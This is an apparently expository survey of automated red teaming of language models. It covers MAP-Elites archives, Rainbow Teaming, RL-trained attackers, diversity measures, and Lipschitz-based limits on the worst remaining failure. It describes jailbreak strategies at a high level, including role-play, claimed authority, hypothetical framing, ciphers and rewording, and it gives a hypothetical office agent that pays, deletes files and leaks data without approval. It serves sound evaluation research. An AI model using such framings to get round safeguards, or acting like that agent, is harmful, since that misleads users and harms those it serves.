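Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites in 2015 to find many good solutions to a problem instead of a single best one. The method needs a score, a way to alter existing solutions, and a descriptor, a rule that assigns each solution to a cell of a grid called the archive. Each cell keeps only the highest-scoring solution found for it so far. In red teaming, the solutions are prompts and the score measures how unsafe the model's response is.

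The search starts by placing a few prompts in the archive. It then repeats a short loop, which *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out line by line:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random.
2. Alter it to make a new prompt. This step is called mutation.
3. Run the model on the new prompt and score the response.
4. Use the descriptor to find the new prompt's cell.
5. Store the new prompt if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there. Otherwise discard it.

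Suppose an archive has four cells, one for each combination of two harms and two writing styles. A cell counts as failing if its prompt scores above 0.5. The scores below are invented.

| New prompt | Score | Cell | Score already there | Result | Cells filled | Cells failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | Fraud, slang | none | Stored | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 0.9 | Fraud, role-play | none | Stored | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
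| C | 0.4 | Fraud, slang | 0.3 | Replaces A | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| D | 0.8 | Fraud, role-play | 0.9 | Discarded | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Coverage usually means the share of cells filled, which is 50 percent here, even though only one cell contains a failure. Prompt D also made the model fail, but the archive has no record of it. If the response to D was harmful in a quite different way from the response to B, the team has lost a distinct failure.

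As in coverage-guided fuzzing, a mediocre input can be worth keeping because a later variation of it may do better.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), the first well-known use of MAP-Elites for red teaming, searched an archive of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Unlike standard MAP-Elites, its search picks a cell first and then asks a language model to rewrite an existing prompt to fit it. A judge compares the responses to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the search keeps the prompt that led to the less safe response.

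Picking the cell first avoids classifier errors and lets the search concentrate on cells with weak prompts. But the label then records only what the rewriting model was asked to write. If the model is asked for role-play and does not produce it, the prompt still fills a role-play cell. One of the two evaluation models checked that each response violated the assigned risk category, but neither checked the style.

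After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the prompts in the archive succeeded against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98 percent did against Mistral and Vicuna. Some of these prompts may expose the same failure, because one effective prompt, lightly edited, may work in many cells. The search therefore rejects new prompts that share too much wording with the prompt they came from. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this filter, the success rate against Llama 2 rose from 92 to 99 percent, but the prompts became more alike. A measure of shared wording, on which 1 means identical texts, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

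Another experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues shows that a nearly full archive can leave out many failures. They trained Llama 2 to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, and afterwards only 0.3 percent of the prompts from three other archives succeeded. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39 percent of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. In many of the same cells, the model still had failures that the earlier archives hadn't contained. A team that only reran its old prompts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was almost solved.

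The number of distinct failures also depends on which classifier judges the outputs. A separate test used the same search to try to produce 100 specific harmful behaviors. One classifier counted successes for 7 of them and another for 41.

### A map of three models

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites with a much finer grid in *Manifold of Failure*. One axis is how indirect a prompt is, from a plain request to a metaphor or hypothetical. The other is how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator. GPT-5-Mini scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes. Dividing each axis into 25 intervals gives 625 cells.

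For each of three models, the search began with 100 prompts and made 15,000 queries, each with a new variation on earlier prompts. Two judge models rated every response in ten categories of harm, and the highest rating became the response's severity score, from 0 to 1. A cell counts as failing if its score is above 0.5.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 394 (63.04%) | 227 (36.32%) | 452 (72.32%) |
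| Cells failing | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Highest severity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average severity of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

(The abstract gives coverage of "up to 63%", which matches Llama-3-8B and overlooks the higher figure for GPT-5-Mini.)

GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage and no failing cells. This makes sense if coverage measures how widely the search explored, since a search can explore much of the grid for a safe model without finding a failure. Coverage of this kind therefore doesn't measure the share of a model's failures that a team has found.

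A comparison with other search methods leads to the same conclusion. PAIR, one of these methods, has a language model repeatedly revise a prompt based on the target's responses. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 63.20 percent of the grid and MAP-Elites only 36.32 percent, but PAIR found 73 failing cells and MAP-Elites found 146. A team that chose its method by coverage would have chosen PAIR, which found half as many failing cells. On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites led on both measures, though its lead in coverage was only ten cells. That difference is too small to mean much, because repeated runs on the same model varied widely in a smaller trial on five other models. For Mistral Large 3, the number of failing cells averaged 146 with a standard deviation of 77.

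The quality-diversity score, a standard way to combine coverage and severity, adds up the severity of all filled cells. It was 366.9 for Llama-3-8B, 165.8 for GPT-OSS-20B and 213.2 for GPT-5-Mini. Munshi and colleagues write that GPT-5-Mini had the lowest score, but their table shows a lower one for GPT-OSS-20B. By this measure, GPT-5-Mini looks worse than GPT-OSS-20B even though it had no failing cells and GPT-OSS-20B had 146. This can happen when many middling scores add up to more than a smaller number of severe ones.

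Those middling scores may not indicate moderate harm either. Every search method tried on GPT-5-Mini, even random sampling, peaked at 0.50. According to the paper's settings, the severity score gives equal weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes and their average probability. If so, a response that both judges vote safe cannot score above 0.5, and this formula may explain the shared peak.

The descriptor depends only on the prompt, so random prompts should fill about the same share of the grid whichever model answers them. But they filled 5.28 percent for Llama-3-8B, 0.80 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 9.01 percent for GPT-5-Mini. This may be because a prompt apparently needs a severity of at least 0.05 to enter an empty cell. If so, coverage depends on the model's responses as well as on how widely the prompts explore the grid. The table must also contain an error, because it lists 173 failing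 cells for a method called GCG on Llama-3-8B but a coverage of 7.20 percent, which is only 45 cells.

The choice of denominator also matters, because the share of filled cells that are failing can stay nearly constant while the number of failing cells drops. Munshi and colleagues put a filter in front of Llama-3-8B that rewrites prompts to make them safer. Coverage fell from 63.0 to 18.7 percent, so the number of failing cells fell from 370 to about 107. They report that the share of filled cells that were failing barely changed, from 93.9 to 91.5 percent, and they argue that defenses of this type cannot remove such regions of failure.

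### What a descriptor should record

Both axes of this map describe prompts, so the failing cells, which Munshi and colleagues call "distinct vulnerability niches", don't necessarily represent different failures. A model that gives the same dangerous answer however indirect the request and whatever authority the writer claims could have hundreds of failing cells but only one type of failure. Different failures can also share a cell. If one prompt produces malware and another produces hate speech, and both are equally indirect and claim equal authority, the archive keeps only the more severe one.

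The scoring model, GPT-5-Mini, is another weak point. It places the prompts on the map, writes many of the variations and is one of the three models under test. Munshi and colleagues found narrow bands of claimed authority where severity changed abruptly, and they suggest that models recognize authority in steps. The bands could also come from how GPT-5-Mini assigns scores, for example if it favors round numbers. Having people score a sample of prompts would help tell these explanations apart.

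A truly behavioral descriptor would be based on the model's response. For a chatbot, it might record the kind of harm, how specific the help was, and whether the model added a warning. For an agent, a model that acts on somebody's behalf, it would record what the agent changed, whether the user had authorized the change, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the agent reported it. The same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs, so testers would have to classify each run separately.

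*ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for agents, partly does this. It sorts confirmed failures by consequence, such as an unauthorized transfer of funds, theft of credentials or destruction of data, and separately by method of attack and by where the attacker's text reached the agent, such as an email or an attached file. Keeping these lists separate is sensible because developers can judge how bad a failure is from its consequence, but get a better idea of what to fix from the method and source.

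Behavioral descriptors also have drawbacks. Testers can't know which cell a prompt belongs to until the model has responded, so they can't aim at an empty cell as directly as Rainbow Teaming does. The classification also depends on a judge. The most serious problem is that an empty cell is ambiguous. In an input grid, the cell for fraud in French is empty if nobody has tried it, but in a grid of failures, the cell for deleted backups could be empty because nobody gave the agent access to backups, because 500 attempts failed to elicit the deletion, or because the agent never deletes backups under any circumstances. Testers therefore need to report attempts alongside failures, and even then they don't know how many of the empty cells they could fill.

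### Ten failures, six counts

The number of distinct failures depends on the rule for deciding when two failures are the same. Suppose an office assistant with access to payments, files and email fails on ten prompts, and the first two prompts differ by one word.

| Failure | Task | Style of request | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay an invoice | Urgent | Sent money without approval |
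| 2 | Pay an invoice | Urgent | Sent money without approval |
| 3 | Pay an invoice | Claims authority | Sent money without approval |
| 4 | Refund a customer | Urgent | Sent money without approval |
| 5 | Refund a customer | Urgent | Sent money without approval |
| 6 | Refund a customer | Plain | Disclosed private data |
| 7 | Tidy a folder | Plain | Deleted files without permission |
| 8 | Tidy a folder | Claims authority | Deleted files without permission |
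| 9 | Tidy a folder | Urgent | Deleted files without permission |
| 10 | Summarize an email | Plain | Disclosed private data |

| Two failures are the same if | Distinct failures |
|---|---|
| the prompts are identical | 10 |
| the prompts differ by at most one word | 9 |
| the task and style are the same | 8 |
| the task is the same | 4 |
| the assistant did the same thing | 3 |
| one repair stops both | 1 |

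The last row assumes that a single change, such as asking the user to confirm before any of these actions, would have stopped all ten. This way of counting is close to how engineers count bugs in ordinary software, and it matters most to a developer. It is hard to apply to language models because developers usually fix them by further training, which can change their behavior in many ways at once.

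Some measures avoid choosing a count and describe how evenly failures are spread. *ASPIRE* uses the Gini-Simpson index, the chance that two failures picked at random belong to different categories:

D = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of failures in category k. The assistant's actions have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so D is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. If the team then finds 90 more unauthorized payments, the shares become 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and D falls to about 0.10, even though the team has still found three types of failure. The index is useful for noticing that most of a search's effort goes to one easy failure, but it hardly changes when the search finds a rare type.

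### Measuring variety from the text

Sorting failures by hand takes time, so most automated methods measure variety from the text of the prompts. The simplest measure is word overlap. Self-BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in each prompt also appear in the other prompts, and averages the result. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which has language models attack while playing different characters, uses 1 minus self-BLEU as its main measure of diversity. A request that is reworded or translated scores as different from the original, even if the model fails in the same way.

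Embeddings are meant to solve this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, define diversity as the average distance over all pairs of successful prompts:

Diversity = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

The sum runs over every pair of the n successful prompts, and cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Like the variance-based measure NLC, this average can fall when a team adds a failure, and it has no total that would show how much is missing.

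A diversity score can also be low when the prompts ask for different things. When OpenRT tested GPT-5.2, a method that encodes every request in a cipher had a diversity score of only 0.055. Its success rate was 14.5 percent on a benchmark of 200 harmful requests, so it must have succeeded on about 29 different ones. The score was low because the encoding made the prompts look alike. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) instead defines diversity by risk category and attack style, so somebody again has to write a list of what to cover.

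Clustering turns distances into a count by grouping nearby prompts. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, show how much the count depends on the similarity measure and the grouping rule. They grouped the same 3,139 prompts from earlier searches either by embedding distance or by whether a language model judged that two prompts implied each other. They combined each measure with two grouping rules. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a group if it is close enough to the group's most successful member. Under the chain rule, it can join by being close to other members, so a group may grow until its most distant members have little in common.

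All four combinations below use the same nominal threshold of 0.10.

| Similarity | Grouping rule | Groups | Prompts left ungrouped | Grouped prompts that were off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 356 | 30% | 0.14% |
| Embedding | Chain | 167 | 25% | 1.7% |
| Implication | Leader | 463 | 50% | 6.6% |
| Implication | Chain | 10 | 39% | 80.6% |

The last row also required more neighbors before a chain could grow. With the same requirement as the embedding version, it would have had 86 groups. Across all the settings that Shelar and Desell tried, the count ranged from 1 to 488. Any estimate of how many failure types remain unseen depends on the choice of settings.

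Some of the counts are more credible than others. In the last row, one group contained 96 percent of the grouped prompts and mixed many topics, so a tester could reject that rule after reading a sample. But the first two rows both have groups that stay on topic, and one has more than twice as many groups as the other, so a tester can't determine the right count by checking for coherence alone.

Producing more groups didn't lead to higher-scoring prompts either. Shelar and Desell ran each combination ten times with 2,000 prompts per run. The embedding chain rule ended with a median of 55 groups and the implication chain rule with 2, yet their 50 most successful prompts had the same median score, 0.80. But the embedding chain rule covered more topics. Its highest-scoring prompts formed 21 groups on 20 topics, while the implication chain rule had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and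 34 of those prompts came from a single starting prompt.

Even a good clustering of prompts doesn't show how many distinct failures a red team has found. Shelar and Desell point out that a difference in wording or meaning doesn't establish that the model behaves differently. A red team that wants to count failures could cluster the responses or the agent's actions instead, although it would still have to choose a threshold.

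### Success and variety

Teams often hope that an attack method with a high success rate also finds many kinds of failure. In OpenRT's comparison on GPT-5.2, the two were only loosely related:

| Attack method | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 99.0% | 0.820 |
| Mousetrap | 97.5% | 0.174 |
| X-Teaming | 75.5% | 0.795 |
| PAIR | 38.5% | 0.787 |
| CodeAttack | 22.0% | 0.108 |

A team that looked only at success would rate the first two methods almost equally. In Wang and colleagues' test, Rainbow Teaming had a success rate of 0.5 percent, or one success in 200. With only one successful prompt, there were no pairs to compare, so the near-zero diversity they report doesn't measure variety or support their conclusion that the method produced almost identical prompts.

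The two can also move in opposite directions within a single search when testers train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes prompts, a judge rewards the ones that succeed, and training makes similar prompts more likely. Once the attacker has found one way to succeed, it gets no extra reward for finding another. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers that succeeded on about 90 percent of harmful requests but settled on a narrow set of framings. Encouraging more varied word choice did little to widen that set. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward has to account for new strategies, not just new wording.

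Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much the attacker's prompts narrowed in three training runs where an attacker and a defender took turns learning. At each stage, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava averaged the embedding distance between prompts for the same request, so that differences between requests couldn't inflate the result, and divided this average by the untrained attacker's average.

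| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept at the end | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Variety kept, comparing prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success on the first try, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success on the first try, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The second row is there because the trained attackers wrote longer prompts, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Length explains part of the loss but not most of it. In two runs, variety rose well above its starting level before falling, so a team that checked only early in training would have seen the opposite trend.

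Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven families. Hypothetical framing, such as presenting a request as fiction, grew from none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes to 63 percent of 5,616 successes late in training. At the last update, this family made up 79 percent of successes in the first run but 32 percent in the third, where three other families also had substantial shares. Embedding variety had fallen by almost the same amount in both runs, so that measure alone would not have revealed the difference in strategy.

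Tava set the stopping point after seeing that variety had fallen below the chosen threshold in all three runs, which makes the final figures look more reliable than they are. An embedding model assigned the families, and nobody checked its assignments by hand. No run kept the defender fixed, so the experiment can't show whether training the attacker and defender together caused the narrowing.

A model trained against a narrow range of attacks can remain vulnerable to others. One defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained gave harmful responses to 4.7 percent of requests on the benchmark HarmBench, the same rate as a defender trained by a rival method. On a collection of jailbreaks in a different style, its rate was 24.0 percent, compared with 10.3 percent for the rival. The researchers suggest that a lack of variety in the training attacks may explain the difference, though the two training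 methods also differ in other ways.

Changing the attacker's objective can make its prompts more varied. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so that equally effective prompts become equally likely. Earlier attackers of this type were unstable and often collapsed onto a few prompts. *Stable-GFlowNet* makes training more stable by comparing prompts in pairs. If one prompt earns twice the reward of another, the attacker should produce it twice as often. The number of unique attack prompts rose from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92 percent. However, these prompts could still be making the model fail in the same few ways.

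## What a coverage percentage says about the worst failure left

Suppose a red team fills an archive with failures, retrains the model on them, and reports that it has repaired 96 percent of the cells. If the model could help somebody build a weapon, how severe the worst remaining failure is matters more than how many cells remain. Readers who see only the percentage may well conclude that little danger is left.

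In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) work out which conclusions follow from a coverage percentage. They study models that score each step of a mathematical solution, which developers use to choose among solutions or to train other models. This setting is much narrower than unsafe behavior in general. A failure here is an edit that makes a correct solution wrong but raises its score, and its severity is the size of the increase, from 0 to 1. Software can check whether the final answer is right, so the experiments don't depend on a judge's opinion. The theorems apply to any archive whose failures have a severity score.

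### Visited, failing and repaired cells

Shihab and Afrin separate three things that a team might mean by coverage:

- Visit coverage is the share of cells in which the search has scored at least one valid attempt.
- Exploit coverage is the share of cells in which it has found a failure above some threshold.
- Repair coverage is the share of cells for which somebody has proved, after the repair, that no failure exceeds a stated severity.

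A team with 100 cells could have visited 90 of them, found failures in 40, retrained the model, and proved a limit on the worst remaining failure in none. Its coverage would be 90, 40 or 0 percent, depending on which of these it counts. Proving a limit is hard because a cell contains far more possible attacks than anybody can try, and an unsuccessful search puts no upper limit on what a better search would find. Shihab and Afrin propose a practical test that counts a cell as repaired if a fresh search finds nothing serious there, but they acknowledge that this isn't proof.

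High exploit coverage doesn't mean the failures are severe. One study searched two scoring models for failures using a grid of 25 cells, with five kinds of edit at five sizes each. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, exploit coverage was 40 percent and the largest rise in score was 0.294. For a model from the RLHFlow project, coverage was 100 percent but the largest rise was only 0.005. Any rise above zero counted as a failure. With a threshold of 0.01, the second model's exploit coverage would have been zero.

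Visit coverage can mislead in the opposite direction. When Munshi and colleagues searched GPT-OSS-20B with MAP-Elites, they filled 36 percent of their map and found 146 failing cells. GCG, which adds an automatically chosen string of characters to a prompt, filled 35 percent and found none. (GCG's figures come from the table with the error noted earlier.)

### What a fraction can bound

Repair coverage is the strongest of the three, so it gives the inference from "96 percent covered" its best chance. Let ρ be the share of cells repaired and ε the proven limit on severity in those cells. Let U be the highest severity in any other cell before the repair, and ζ the largest increase that the repair causes in any of those other cells, which Shihab and Afrin call spillover. Their finite-cell theorem gives three limits on what remains after the repair:

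worst cell ≤ max(ε, U + ζ)

average over cells ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ)

share of cells above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

The proof bounds the severity of each cell, which is at most ε if the cell is repaired and at most U + ζ if it isn't. The worst severity is therefore at most the larger of these bounds, and the average is at most their weighted average. Only unrepaired cells can have a severity above ε, and they make up 1 − ρ of the total.

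Suppose a team has repaired 96 of 100 cells to a severity of at most 0.02, and knows nothing about the other four except that severity never exceeds 1. The average is then at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 1, or about 0.06, and at most 4 percent of cells are above 0.02. But the limit on the worst cell is still 1, the same as before the repairs. The average also counts every cell equally, while real requests may not be spread evenly. If half of them fall in the four unrepaired cells, the average severity per request could be as high as 0.51.

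The fraction of cells repaired is not enough to establish a tighter limit on the severity of the worst cell. Suppose every cell starts with the same severity g, and the repair reduces a fraction ρ of them to zero without affecting the rest. As long as ρ is below 1, at least one cell still has severity g. The worst case is therefore g whether the team has repaired 10 percent of the cells or 99.9 percent, regardless of which ones it chose.

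Real models are unlikely to be equally bad everywhere, so a high coverage percentage can be reassuring if severe cells are rare. If one cell is far worse than the others and the team repairs 96 percent of cells at random, it has a 96 percent chance of repairing the worst one. With ten equally severe cells in a large grid, though, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent. Red teams also don't choose cells at random. The cells they leave are often those their search method had trouble reaching, and an attacker may use another method.

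Spillover can make the remaining cells worse. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. Training a model on attacks that mostly followed two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. A team that retrains a model therefore has to test the unrepaired cells again.

### An experiment with known severities

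Shihab and Afrin illustrate the theorem on an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities are all known. They gave most cells low severities, added a few smooth peaks, and scaled the results so that the highest was 1. A search then moved between neighboring cells, and they reset the severity of each cell it had reached to 0.0167. The last column below shows what the worst remaining severity would be if it shrank in proportion to the share of cells left uncovered.

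| Search steps | Cells covered | Worst severity left | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

As coverage rose from 55 to 82 percent, the search covered more than 150 additional cells, but the worst severity didn't change. At 96 percent, about 23 cells remained, and the worst of them was more than ten times as severe as the proportional guess. At 99.8 percent, one cell remained, with a severity of 0.149.

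The experiment shows that coverage can be a poor guide to how bad the worst remaining failure is, even on a fairly ordinary landscape. It can't show how poor a guide coverage is in real models, because the experimenters designed the landscape and made every repair perfect.

In a more realistic repair, they trained the Qwen scoring model on failures from one set of problems and attacked it again on 54 other problems. The average rise in score shrank by 57 to 72 percent, depending on the training run, but the largest rise shrank by only 36 to 47 percent, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Training on failures from random edits worked at least as well as training on failures from the archive, so the archive's organization into cells didn't improve the repair.

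### The covering radius

To limit the worst case, a team needs some reason to believe that untested attacks resemble tested ones. One way to make this precise is to choose a distance d between attacks and assume that severity changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|severity(x) − severity(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and L a Lipschitz constant. The covering radius r is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. If no tested attack has a severity above ε after the repair, then

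worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

Every possible attack lies within r of some test. That test's severity is at most ε, and the attack's severity can exceed it by at most L × r.

Suppose two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, describe every attack completely. The distance between two attacks is the larger of their differences on the two features. A team divides the square of possible feature values into 100 cells with sides of 0.1 and tests the center of each. No test scores above 0.05, and L is 2.

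| Tests | Cells tested | Covering radius | Limit on the worst severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 100% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Four separate cells missing, away from the edges | 96% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| A block of four missing in one corner | 96% | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The last two suites have the same coverage, but the limit is more than twice as high when the gaps are together. The covering radius depends on where the gaps are, which the percentage doesn't measure.

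Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on the 25 cells of the Qwen archive. They set the distance between two different kinds of edit to at least 1, and the distance between the smallest and largest edits of the same kind to 1. With L at 0.46 and ε at 0.02, the limit was 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, whether they included the 5 or the 20 most severe cells. It fell to 0.02 only when they included all 25.

The lack of progress comes partly from the order in which cells were added. Five tests, each a medium-sized edit of a different kind, would have done better than the 20 that were used, because every cell would have been within 0.5 of a test, which gives a limit of 0.25.

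Shihab and Afrin present these figures as an illustration, not a guarantee. Their L is the largest ratio they observed, so the true value could be higher. The distance also depends only on each attack's cell. Two edits in the same cell are at distance zero, so if one raises the score by 0.3 and the other doesn't raise it, no value of L satisfies the condition. A proper distance also has to reflect the problem and the wording, which adds many more dimensions.

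### How the number of tests grows

Cells with sides of 0.1 number 10 along each dimension, so there are 10ᵈ of them in d dimensions.

| Dimensions | Cells with sides of 0.1 | Cells with sides of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 10 trillion |

At one test per second, 10 billion tests would take more than 300 years. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions. Real prompts may occupy only a thin part of the embedding space, which would reduce the number of tests needed, but a team would have to show that attackers' prompts also stay within that part.

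Choosing each test in light of earlier results helps less than one might hope. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) studies how many tests it takes to find a function's highest value to within ε and prove that the error is no larger. The number is greatest, about (L/ε)ᵈ, when the function is flat, as it is for a uniformly safe model. Suppose L is 2 and a team has already found a severity of 0.9. A test that scores 0.2 then rules out anything worse than 0.9 within a distance of 0.35. But if every test scores 0.05, a slightly higher score could lie between any two of them.

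A red team usually needs to show only that no score exceeds a fixed limit, such as 0.5, which is easier when the model is safe. If L is 2, a test that scores 0.05 rules out scores above 0.5 within a distance of 0.225, so a grid of 9 such tests is enough in two dimensions. The same spacing takes 59,049 tests in ten dimensions, which is a lot but feasible. The number of tests depends heavily on L. Munshi and colleagues estimated an L of 6.75 for Llama-3-8B, which would require 64 tests in two dimensions and about a billion in ten.

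### Whether similar prompts get similar responses

A judge's yes-or-no verdict can't change gradually. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about classifiers, whose answers jump at a boundary, and applies the condition to the underlying scores instead. For a language model, testers could apply it to the probability of an unsafe response over many runs of the same prompt. They would still need a distance measure under which this probability changes slowly.

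The simplest candidate is edit distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes it as a proper distance for text. Different texts are always at least one edit apart, so if severity runs from 0 to 1, L can't exceed 1. But this doesn't help much, because if even one edit to one prompt can take severity from 0 to 1, L is exactly 1, and a team can get a severity limit below 1 only by testing every prompt.

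Small edits to a prompt can have large effects on refusal rates. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one irrelevant word associated with harm to the end of harmful prompts that eight models had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing one word with a synonym in harmless prompts that a model had refused lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points. These are averages over many prompts, whereas L depends on the largest change for any pair.

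Measuring coverage by distance in meaning does no better. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful requests in seven other grammatical forms, keeping the meaning the same, and tried them on 16 models. With the form that worked best on each model, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than with the original form. Counting ten tries magnifies the effect. For Gemma-2 2B, the rise was 60 points over ten tries but 24 when the model gave a single response with no randomness. Even 24 points is a large difference between prompts that a distance based on meaning would treat as nearly identical.

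A distance based on the model's own concept of harmfulness would fail in the same way. Klerings and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the models' activations recognized harmful requests about equally well in every grammatical form, so the models still represented the harm even when they refused less often. Zhang and colleagues offer a more promising candidate, a direction in the activations just before the model starts to respond. The further an added word moved the activations along this direction, the more refusals tended to rise, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.77 across the eight models. This is useful for finding influential words, but it can't establish a worst-case limit because a correlation allows exceptions.

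Behavior may be stable for some kinds of request and erratic for others, and a single L has to fit the most erratic kind. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, reworded about 65 harmful requests 25 times each for two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The models refused about 95 percent of the rewordings, but 28 percent of the requests to GPT-4o and 32 percent of those to GPT-4.1 got through at least partly in one or more rewordings. Some rewordings asked for less detail, so they weren't all equally harmful. Requests for malware code never succeeded, while rewordings of requests for ransomware text succeeded 16 percent of the time on one model and 24 percent on the other.

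*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) reports direct evidence of smoothness, though for reasoning and coding tasks. Its experiment slightly disturbed the embeddings of 100 prompts and compared the change in the model's next-word probabilities with the change in the estimated value of the text that would follow. The average slope was 0.04, and 95 percent of individual ratios were no higher than 1.5. This supports the idea that models usually respond smoothly, but an attacker would look for cases like the other 5 percent, where the ratio was higher.

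Munshi and colleagues assume smoothness on their map of indirectness and claimed authority, or between embeddings. But they also report that small changes in these two features can flip GPT-OSS-20B between high and low severity, which casts doubt on that assumption. The centers of neighboring cells on the map are 0.04 apart, so a jump in severity from 0 to 1 between them would require an L of 25.

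### Proving or enforcing smoothness

Developers could instead derive L from the network's weights, but a language model's attention layers make this hard. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite L if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Bounding the inputs gives a finite L, but it may be enormous.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with enforced limits on L. A model with an L below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the constraint until their model matched the ordinary one, the provable limit on L rose to 10²⁶⁴. The true L is probably far smaller, since activations stayed well below their theoretical maximum, but a guarantee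 has to be based on the provable limit.

Randomized smoothing enforces stability by changing the system so that it runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The larger the majority, the further an attacker must alter the input to change the outcome. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts the idea to text. Smoothing takes a lot of compute, however. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of altered copies at tens to hundreds of thousands per input. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, and only near checked inputs.

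A team can avoid using distances if it assumes that the model has a finite number of weaknesses. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) proves that if there are N weaknesses, and each round of testing finds each remaining one with probability at least p, then ln(N/δ)/p rounds are enough to find them all with probability 1 − δ. With 576 weaknesses and a 1 percent chance of finding each per round, 936 rounds give 95 percent confidence. But p can be no higher than the chance of finding the weakness that is hardest to detect. If the team's methods can never trigger one of the weaknesses, p is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

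### What a team would have to measure

To calculate a worst-case limit from a distance, a team needs a value for every term in the formula, and each value must be at least as high as the true one. Ordinary testing tends to give values that are too low.

To estimate L, testers would write pairs of prompts, some close together and some far apart, and compare how severely the model fails on each prompt. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests a way to build such pairs, using one rewrite that keeps the meaning, one that drops a single element of the request and one that drops several. Testers would also have to search for the pairs with the most abrupt changes, because a random sample will probably miss them. Even then, the largest ratio they find between the difference in severity and the distance is only a lower limit on L.

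Random variation makes L harder to measure when two prompts are close together. Suppose two prompts are 0.01 apart and the model fails on each half the time. If testers run each prompt ten times, chance alone will typically make the measured failure rates differ by about 0.22, which looks like an L of 22. With 1,000 runs each, the typical error in L falls to about 2.

The covering radius has to account for prompts that attackers might write, not just those in the archive. Testers could estimate it by looking for realistic prompts far from every tested prompt, but they might overlook the most distant ones. The remaining term, ε, has to hold for all the tested prompts at once, so testers must add a margin for sampling error. Retraining changes the model, so they would have to measure L and ε again afterward.

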